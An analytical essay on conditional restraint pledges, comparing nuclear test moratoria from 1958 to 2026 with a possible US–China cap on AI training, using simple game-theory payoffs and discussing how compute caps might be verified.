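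The physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that he had decided to resume tests that autumn. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and tested on 1 September. On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, but the Soviet tests continued. On 5 September, Kennedy ordered tests that would produce no fallout (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first took place on 15 September.

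The Soviet announcement cited the Berlin crisis to justify the tests. The White House (1961) called this a pretext because Moscow had created the crisis. At Geneva that November, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin gave a different reason, saying that the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. Tsarapkin's reason fits the tests better. The Soviet Union held more than 40 in two months, and by American estimates over half were mainly for developing new weapons.

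Kennedy did not have to respond with atmospheric tests. Macmillan did not think the United States had to reply in kind, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, believed the country could forgo them without endangering its security. Others feared that continued restraint would look weak. In March 1962, Kennedy announced a Pacific test series in a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). He conceded that the Soviet tests alone had not given Moscow superiority, but argued that another series might if the West made no further progress. The American atmospheric tests ran from April to November. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

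### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He also announced new talks in Moscow, where negotiators agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 25 July. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

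Kennedy's pledge deserves some of the credit for the agreement. Until that spring, Khrushchev had rejected any treaty that left out underground tests, and he praised Kennedy's speech warmly. But Burr and Montford also credit secret messages between the leaders, and the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had made both governments more interested in an agreement. Kennedy said his declaration was no substitute for a treaty.

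The pledge also required little sacrifice, because both countries had just finished large atmospheric series and could go on testing underground. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests in total, most of them after the treaty. Allowing underground tests also avoided the dispute over inspections that had prevented a complete ban.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China tested its first weapon in October 1964, and France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union left the treaty in response. A party could withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

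### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced on 29 July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. This was a step-down promise because the Soviet Union stopped first and would resume if the United States did not follow.

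Ronald Reagan's administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium. It argued that the Soviet Union had just completed an intensive series of tests and could easily pause, while the United States still had new warheads to develop and old ones to check. It said the country would need to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them for deterrence. It also said Moscow had probably exceeded an existing limit on the size of underground tests, and it wanted better ways of measuring explosions before it discussed a ban. American officials also cited 1961, when the United States had lost time because the Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret.

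Gorbachev kept changing when his moratorium would end. In January 1986, he extended it to the end of March, and in March he said it would continue until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet Union declared that it was no longer bound, but it did not resume testing. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to August, and then to the end of the year.

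In December 1986, the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February. The Soviet halt had lasted almost 19 months, during which the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

The moratorium changed some minds in Washington. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to halt most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring equipment on its territory. House leaders dropped the measure that October to avoid weakening Reagan's bargaining position before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. But the administration had little reason to stop testing, since it got Soviet restraint without offering any of its own. Each extension of the moratorium also made Gorbachev's threat to resume testing less believable.

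### The American law of 1992

Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991, and this time Congress responded. A law that took effect in October 1992 suspended American tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more by the end of September 1996, mainly to improve safety, and banned all tests after that unless another state tested. President George H. W. Bush objected to the restrictions but signed the spending bill that contained them. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 23 September 1992.

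Bill Clinton did not use any of the tests the law allowed. In July 1993, he extended the moratorium for over a year, provided that no other country tested. China tested that October. Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests, but then extended the moratorium again anyway. France tested from September 1995 to January 1996, and China kept testing until July 1996. The United States still did not test, and in September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect because some of the countries that must ratify it have not.

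In May 1998, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, so by its terms the 1992 law no longer prohibited American tests. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States did not resume testing after any of these tests, so the law's ban cannot explain American restraint since 1998.

The United States could manage without tests. It already had data from more than 1,000 of its own, while China had conducted 45. In *Donald Trump's Nuclear Delusions*, Senator Edward Markey (2026) puts the cost of sustaining the country's warheads at $25 billion a year. Part of the money pays for supercomputers, X-ray machines and lasers that let scientists study warheads without nuclear explosions. If all nuclear powers resumed testing, China would probably benefit more than the United States.

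### Four explanations

People have blamed the failures on how easy the moratoria were to start, countries that had not joined, secret preparations for tests, and the lack of a rule for ending the moratoria. The table compares the two failed moratoria with the two promises that did better.

| Promise | Did stopping stay cheap for both sides? | Who tested outside it? | Could a rival prepare unseen? | Did the terms define what would end it? | Result |
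|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958–61 | No | France | Easily | Only partly | Soviet tests resumed after 34 months |
| Kennedy's atmospheric pledge, 1963 | Yes | France and China, later | Easily | Yes | Treaty within two months |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | No; the United States wanted new tests throughout | France and Britain | Less easily | Yes, but the terms kept changing | The United States never joined |
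| American law of 1992 | Yes | China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea | Less easily | Yes | Restraint continued after the ban lapsed |

All four promises began when the country making them had little immediate need to test, so that can't by itself explain why some failed. The promises that succeeded were the ones where both sides continued to have little need for the tests they had stopped. In December 1959, Kistiakowsky could say that no weapon in development needed immediate tests, but by 1961 both militaries had new designs to try. After 1963, the superpowers could develop weapons underground, and after 1992, the United States relied on computers and laboratory experiments.

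Four cases are not many, and it is easier to judge how much a government gave up by halting tests once we know whether it resumed them. Even so, the pattern suggests some caution about when an AI pledge begins. A country whose developers have just released their best models could accept a cap on training runs while giving up little, but it might be much less willing to keep the cap a year later, when those developers were ready to train the next ones.

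Tests by outsiders caused less trouble than the 1960 episode suggests. France's four tests hardly threatened the Soviet Union, whose own 1961 series was ten times as large. But they gave Moscow an argument for resuming, because it had promised not to resume unless "the Western powers" did, and France was one of them. The 1963 treaty stayed in force despite Chinese and French atmospheric tests, and the United States continued to refrain from testing despite tests by five other countries. An outsider seems to matter when its tests threaten one of the parties or give an excuse to a party that already wants to resume. A capable AI developer in a third country could be a greater threat to the United States and China than France was to the Soviet Union.

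The Soviet Union's secret preparations explain much of the distrust that followed the moratorium's collapse in 1961. Kennedy told Americans that the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". He also rejected keeping a test series permanently ready, because top scientists would not go on preparing an experiment that might never take place. The United States held a small underground test two weeks after the Soviets resumed, but did not begin its atmospheric series for almost eight months. A country that prepares in secret can therefore gain a head start even if its rival resumes testing in response. If Khrushchev had had to prepare openly, the Americans could have prepared too, and he would have gained less by resuming.

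Keeping staff ready might be easier in AI. A developer under a cap could move its researchers and chips to smaller models or to serving customers, then return to large training runs fairly quickly. This would reduce its losses if a rival broke the cap, but would also make it easier for the developer to break the cap itself.

The lack of a rule for ending a moratorium had mixed effects. After December 1959, the United States had promised to announce a resumption but not to wait before testing, and the Soviet Union gave only two days' warning in 1961. A notice period like the three months in the 1963 treaty would have made a surprise resumption less useful, though Khrushchev might have ignored it. But the moratorium survived in November 1958 because Eisenhower chose not to use his right to resume, and Clinton made a similar choice in 1993. Such a right allows a government to test without forcing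 it to, much as Australia's climate conditions allowed a deeper cut without requiring one. A government can therefore overlook a breach if it still prefers mutual restraint, or use the breach as an opportunity to test if it wants to.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, just before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to Euronews' *بعد ثلاثة عقود.. الولايات المتحدة تستأنف اختبار الأسلحة النووية بأمر من ترامب* (2025), he told reporters that other countries all seemed to be testing, so it was appropriate for the United States to test too.

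Some people thought President Trump's order to test nuclear weapons meant nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that he addressed the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons. A few days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

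In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, defined "equal basis" more specifically. He said it meant responding to a standard that China or Russia had already set, which ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to Malay Mail's *US accuses China of secret nuclear blasts, to resume own testing* (2026). He accused China of a small secret test in 2020, which China denies and international monitors could not confirm. On this reading, the order commits the United States to matching its rivals' tests instead of their restraint, and the level of US testing would depend on its own estimate of how much they test in secret.

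Russia has made a conditional promise too. It withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in November 2023 but said it would not test as long as the United States refrained, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports. Vladimir Putin repeated in November 2025 that Russia would test if the United States did. Markey warns that even a small American test would give Russia and China an excuse for large tests, from which they would learn more than the United States would.

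None of the five official nuclear powers has carried out a full test since the mid-1990s, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. In the article, the head of the test ban treaty's organisation warns that one test could set off a "domino effect". In September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026).

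The United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test after a presidential order, according to a Congressional Research Service estimate cited by Euronews. The delay gives its rivals a long warning, but it also gives the United States a reason to begin preparing before it has decided to test. Rivals would find it hard to tell whether it was preparing as a precaution or had already decided to test.

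### Putin's offer on warhead limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025, Putin said that Russia would keep to these limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance between them.

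The offer avoided several of the problems of the test moratoria because it named one rival, used existing numerical limits and had a fixed duration. It also required Russia to give up little, since Russia had little to gain from an expensive build-up while it was fighting in Ukraine. But the offer did not revive inspections, which had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia had also suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, so each country would have had to rely on its own intelligence.

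Trump said in October 2025 that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally accepted it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that when the treaty expired, there were reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by August there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

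The United States is waiting for China to accept limits on its 600 or so warheads, but China wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make substantial cuts first. Russia says future talks with Washington must also take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they agreed to hold dialogues on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits. The American demand that China take part is more reasonable than the Soviet complaint about France in 1961, since China's arsenal is growing quickly. But keeping the old limits for another year would have needed only Washington's agreement, and the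 United States could have kept pressing China to join.

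## When would an offer to match make racing on AI less attractive?

An offer to match makes racing less attractive to a country that races mainly because it fears being the only one to hold back. If the country races because it wants to win, the offer works only when its rival is likely to catch it cheating early enough to respond. The offer's effect therefore depends on how much each government thinks a lead is worth. President Trump talks as if a lead would decide the contest, while there is less evidence about the views of China's leaders, and it is more mixed.

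### Two versions of the race

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If both race, they spend heavily and take more risks, and neither gets ahead. Let W be a country's payoff from racing while the other holds back. Unlike the payoffs in the matching models, W can include the satisfaction of being ahead.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets W |
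| A races | A gets W, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If W is 4, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

If W is 2, a lead is still worth something, but less than a world in which nobody races. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing if p is 50% or more. In this situation, called an assurance game, two countries that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

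The confidence A needs rises quickly as a lead becomes more valuable. It is two thirds if W is 2.5 and about 91% if W is 2.9. Once W exceeds 3, A prefers to race even if it is certain that B will hold back.

### Which fears does a conditional offer remove?

In the assurance game, the only reason to race is the fear of holding back alone and getting 0. A conditional offer removes most of that fear. If A promises to hold back once B does, A cannot end up holding back alone. B can also expect A to keep its promise, because once B holds back, A gets 3 by following and only 2 by racing.

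But an announcement by itself is weak evidence that A will hold back. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in some games of this kind, a player benefits from the other's cooperation even if it doesn't plan to cooperate itself. Here A gets 2 by racing alone and 1 if both race, so it wants B to hold back even if it plans to race. A would therefore make the same promise whether or not it was sincere. B might reasonably want to see A act first, which is another reason for two governments to start with small steps.

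In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional offer still protects A from holding back alone, but A is still tempted to race and win. If B holds back first, A can break its promise and get a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If both start holding back on the same day, each can gain by secretly racing again the next day. B then also has to fear that A will accept the deal in order to cheat. The offer needs a way to catch cheating or some other penalty for it.

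The two countries may also value a lead differently. If a lead is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, A will willingly keep a mutual bargain as long as it trusts B, while B will keep it only if it expects A to catch it cheating. But neither government can see how much the other values a lead, and a government that wanted to cheat would claim to value it very little.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back and B secretly races. With probability d, A finds out in time and races too, so B gets 1. Otherwise B wins alone and gets W. If W is 4, B gets d + 4(1 − d) on average by cheating, or 4 − 3d. Keeping the agreement gives B 3, so B has no reason to cheat if d is at least one third. For any W above 3, d must be at least (W − 3)/(W − 1).

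| Payoff from winning alone (W) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | None, since holding back together already pays more |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 13 | 83% |
| 103 | 98% |

Inspection can be imperfect if winning alone is worth only a little more than mutual restraint. But A must also respond in time, which is hard. The United States, for example, took almost eight months to answer the Soviet atmospheric tests of 1961 with its own. Suppose A would discover 90% of secret training runs but could restart its own programme soon enough in only half of those cases. Then d is 45%, which is enough if winning alone is worth 4 but not if it is worth 5. A could raise d by reacting to weaker evidence, but this would cause more false alarms.

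The result also depends on how bad a race would be. If both countries expected to get 0 from racing together instead of 1, the required d at W = 4 would fall from 33% to 25%, because a cheater would lose more if caught. But if a mutual race were worth less than 0, A would do better to keep holding back than to race after catching B cheating, so B might not believe A's threat to race.

### Belief in a decisive lead

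An offer to match is least likely to sway a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate permanently. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this idea as "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way across every form of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI would provide it, partly because the leader would have to be able to prevent unacceptable nuclear retaliation. But a government may act on the belief even if it is false.

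Such a belief raises the payoff from winning. At W = 13, a country with a 20% chance of getting away with cheating would cheat, because its average payoff from doing so would be 3.4. No treaty has given rivals much better than an 80% chance of detecting activity inside buildings.

It also lowers the payoff from losing. In the assurance game, W is 2 and neither country wants to race alone. If the country left behind gets −8 instead of 0, A has to be 90% confident that B will hold back before A does the same, up from 50%. Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone could then race. A conditional offer can protect A from holding back alone at the start, but not from a rival that cheats later without A noticing.

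Finally, a decisive lead in AI would make late detection of cheating worthless. In an ordinary rivalry, a country that discovers cheating after two years can still catch up or retaliate in trade, but if its rival's lead is permanent, it is too late to do either.

Fear of the technology makes racing less attractive. Suppose winning is worth 13 if all goes well, but racing risks a disaster that the racing country values at −20. Once the chance of disaster exceeds about 30%, the average payoff from racing alone falls below the 3 that the country would get if both sides held back. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. Two governments with the same laboratories and the same rival can therefore be in different games if one thinks a disaster is more likely. Persuading a rival that the danger is real could help an agreement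 as much as better inspections would.

### What does Washington believe?

Trump has made statements that fit both versions of the race. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, he said he didn't mind guardrails but objected to any rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). This is the fear of holding back alone, which a cap that China also adopted would partly address. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him saying in the same interview that if the United States didn't have the technology, China would, and that China has no guardrails. So he thinks Chinese restraint is unlikely. His claim about guardrails is wrong, because China has had rules on generative AI since 2023, though they don't cap training runs.

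His September remarks are harder to reconcile with a matching offer. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, when asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". This suggests a high W. An equal cap would be unattractive to a leader who thinks this way, even if China complied fully, because China could catch up to the cap while American developers were held there.

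Trump also rates the danger as low. Financial Express reports that in September he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, though by November he said the risks were manageable. The heads of some leading American developers disagree with him about slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown the day before Trump's September remarks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, says Trump and his allies dismiss such concerns as overblown or self-serving, and thinks significant legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. A serious accident might raise Washington's estimate of the danger.

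Public remarks are weak evidence of a government's payoffs. A president who privately wanted a mutual cap would have reason to sound reluctant so that China would offer more for it. News reports also disagree about what Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) gives his words as "globalist regulation". An American president could oppose globalist regulation and still accept a bargain with China alone, but opposition to all robust regulation would leave little to bargain over. In both versions he also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology.

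The day after the summit, Trump said that the United States was first and China second, and that "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). If he means it, an offer would be simpler, because an American condition would have to name only China. The vague guardrails that he and Xi discussed in Shenzhen do not show whether he would accept such a condition.

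### Is China racing towards the same goal?

Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. If China's government mainly wanted to spread existing AI through its economy, it would see less to gain from winning the race to build such systems, and the two countries might be closer to an assurance game than Washington assumes.

China's official plans give some support to this reading. The "AI Plus" policy, which its State Council published in August 2025, is largely about adoption in science, industry, public services and consumer products. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence that China was racing to build a decisive form of AI was weak, and that acting on the belief that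 it was could help make it true.

Other evidence points towards a race. A 2017 state plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people in all areas. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was pursuing it too. American officials now warn that Chinese laboratories are quickly closing the gap and accuse them of stealing American intellectual property, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. Even if the gap is closing, that doesn't show that China is aiming for AGI, since a country that wanted better factory software would also want better models.

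It's hard to infer China's intentions from its behaviour because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. A government that wanted AGI but lacked computing power might concentrate on applications, just as one that didn't want AGI would. If it later obtained the chips, its priorities could look different. Chinese companies' goals are also an imperfect guide, because the state could take over a promising project if it changed its mind about AGI.

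The Daily Jagran reports that at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build up their capabilities. This public message is about access to AI and is not an offer to hold back. It suits a country that is behind and expects the leading country to use its advantage.

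China has its own reasons to doubt American restraint. Business Standard reports that days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips in other countries. China could easily conclude that the United States wants to win regardless of what China does. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each side as seeing the other as the problem before the September summit. If each thought the other less than 50% likely to hold back, both would race even in the assurance game.

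On balance, the research supports some doubt that Beijing shares the American companies' goal, but it does not justify confidence that Beijing would decline a lead if it could get one. The United States could find out by offering to match, provided that it asked for something China would give up only if it valued mutual restraint.

### Does deregulation help a country win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) asks whether racing delivers what governments expect from it. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. One example is a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but that never became law. Abiri does not dispute that the United States and China are rivals, and he leaves to others the argument over whether "arms race" is the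 right metaphor.

Abiri says this belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that extra speed creates a lasting lead, but he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but he argues that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. He expects such racing to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the means of making biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems nobody can control.

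Each claim would change the payoffs. If leads disappear within months, W is small. If good rules are only a small burden, a country that regulates alone gets more than 0. If W is below 3 and a country gets more than 1 by holding back alone, it should hold back whatever its rival does. Making its rules conditional would then only delay rules it should want anyway.

The argument is much stronger for safety tests and incident reports than for a cap on training runs. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research he draws on about regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A car maker can respond to an emissions limit by designing a better engine, but a cap on training runs directly restricts what developers are trying to improve. A country can also race with strict safety rules in place, so the case against deregulation does not establish that racing is foolish.

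His evidence on leads is also open to question. A narrow gap in average test scores can hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks, and the figures cover a short period. Patell and Guest suggest that leads may compound, because a country with better AI could use it to develop the next system faster. A lead of a few months could then grow instead of disappearing. Whether leads disappear or compound is probably the most important factual disagreement behind the value of W, and past gaps cannot settle it if AI has only recently become useful for AI research.

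Fast copying also weakens the case for acting alone. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, American rules won't protect Americans from a Chinese model that anyone can download. The United States might still gain from regulating its own developers, but it would gain considerably more if China did the same.

### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest instead propose making it less frightening to lose the race. They worry that if China or another rival expected American AI to threaten its survival, it might attack before the United States could build that AI. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would show that it would not threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI made doing so easy. The United States could keep developing AI in the meantime.

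In the assurance game with a loser's payoff of −8, a believable promise of this kind might raise that payoff to 0 and lower the confidence a rival needs from 90% to 50%. It could also reduce what the United States would gain from winning, so detection of American cheating would not need to be as reliable.

The promise has to be believable after the United States has won. Patell and Guest discuss two broad ways to make it so. Costly signals are actions whose cost reveals a government's intentions or changes its incentives, such as a public pledge that it could not break without damaging its reputation. Foreclosure guarantees would make it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival. Their more practical ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave.

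They identify two serious problems. The first is that the balance of power would shift. If exploiting a lead was worth 13 to an aggressive government and keeping its word was worth 3, the penalty for breaking the pledge would have to be more than 10 to deter it. The damage to its reputation may be much smaller than that, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant country would depend less on others' future goodwill. The second is that intentions change. A rival may believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change the current one.

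Patell and Guest reply that restraint does not have to reassure a rival completely. Before attacking, a rival would have to think that a decisive lead was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that it would use the lead to destroy its rivals. Suppose the rival thinks the first is 50% likely, and each of the others is 50% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%. If American measures halved the rival's estimate for the third, that chance would fall to about 6%, which might be enough to prevent a war. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

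Patell and Guest answer two objections. The first is that companies, not the US government, are building these systems. They reply that the government could buy or take control of them, and that rivals may see little difference between the companies and the government. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. The second objection is that reassuring a rival is a concession. They reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war, and that it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability over the ability to win.

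A promise about use does less to reduce the incentive to race. China could believe that the United States would never threaten its survival and still expect to lose markets, influence and military strength, so its payoff from losing might remain well below its payoff from mutual restraint. The promise also does not reduce the danger of an accident during development, which might even grow if American developers felt free to go faster once rivals were less likely to attack. Nor does it lower the value China places on winning. Only a Chinese promise could do that, and the United States would have as much trouble believing it as China would have believing the American one.

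## How would a country know that its rival had matched, or had cheated?

A country could confirm only part of a rival's restraint on AI. It would have a fair chance of noticing a very large new data centre, and it could test many of the models that the rival's developers release. It would learn little about the developers' research unless someone involved talked. It would also sometimes suspect a breach when there was none. Whether a conditional promise lasts therefore depends partly on how it defines a breach and how quickly each side responds to one.

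### What must a trigger specify?

A usable trigger specifies which act counts, how to measure it, who judges whether it has happened, by when, how large a breach must be to count, and what the other side may then do. Gaps lead to disputes, as they did over Australia's climate conditions, which didn't specify who would judge whether they had been met.

The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis points out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the nuclear test ban treaty does not define an explosion, so China and Russia may think it allows very small chain reactions. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiating countries all understood the treaty to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Because that understanding is not written into the treaty, it is easier to dispute later.

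The table shows how a pledge might fill in the list for three kinds of restraint. The numbers are only examples.

| | Cap on training runs | Tests before release | Halt to a class of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Training a model above a set size | Releasing a model without the agreed tests | Working on a listed topic |
| Measure | Total computation used | Results on named tests | No obvious unit |
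| Who judges | Each government, using inspectors' data | Each government, by testing the released model | Each government, from interviews and informants |
| By when | 30 days after each quarterly report | 30 days after release | No natural date |
| Size that counts | More than 10% over the cap | Any model above a set size | Hard to define |
| What follows | The other side may train one model of the same size | A penalty unrelated to testing | The other side may resume the research |

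The penalty for skipping a test should be unrelated to testing, because A has its own reasons to keep testing whatever B does.

### What could a rival observe today?

A cap on training runs leaves the most physical evidence of the three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

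The lower a cap on training compute is, the more easily a country could hide a run that breaks it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 770 chips one month and draw 1 MW. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 260,000 chips three months and draw over 330 MW. Only about 500 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, so someone studying the power grid might notice the larger run but would probably miss the smaller one. A strict cap is therefore harder to check from a distance, and needs chip tracking and inspectors.

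Even the larger run might go undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power a secret site without using the public grid. It also reports that the amount of computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same run would need about a tenth of the power after five years.

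*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including infrared satellite images, suppliers' records, inspections of suspicious sites and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. Developers could make these methods less effective by spreading a training run over many small sites, but an extremely scattered network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, noise or images would reveal a cluster of chips hidden under the sea, which it says nobody had seriously investigated.

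Special hardware could make monitored sites easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes equipment that could verify how much computation a training run used and how the model scored on safety tests. This would not reveal training at data centres without the equipment. Inspectors could detect some of that training by trying to match every published model to a verified run, since a model without a match would suggest a secret run. They would still miss a model that an army trained for itself and never published.

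A cap on training computation also doesn't stop developers from finding better methods, so a country could keep its promise while its models improved quickly. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds each year, then after three years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as one using 27 times the computation today.

Mandatory tests are easier to check once a model is public, because the rival can run the same tests and compare the results. But the rival cannot tell whether the developer ran them before the release, or see models that the developer uses only internally. A pledge could cover some of these internal models by treating a model as released once it can act on the open internet, but the rival would then need access to the developer's internal records to check compliance.

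A halt to research is the hardest to observe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes using interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect banned research. A rival could also watch scientific journals, but a lack of new papers might mean that the research has either stopped or become secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb.

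Private companies complicate all three promises, because a developer could break one without its government's knowledge. A pledge might count this as a breach only if the government ordered it or failed to stop it within 30 days of finding out, but that would reward a government for not monitoring its developers. If the 30 days started when the company found out, governments would have a reason to demand prompt reports.

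### Two suspected nuclear tests

On 18 August 1997, the CIA told senior American officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon two days earlier on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain. The accusation could have had serious consequences, because the 1992 US law banned American tests only as long as other countries refrained. But the event was almost certainly an earthquake about 80 miles out at sea, according to Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*.

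The analysts had some reason to be suspicious. Satellite photographs showed Russian technicians lowering equipment into the ground at the test site, much as they had before past tests. The analysts set aside data from stations in Russia and Sweden because they thought the sensors were badly calibrated. They decided that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the site. Their alert omitted this uncertainty and, through an error that officials could not explain, gave the coordinates of an old Russian test.

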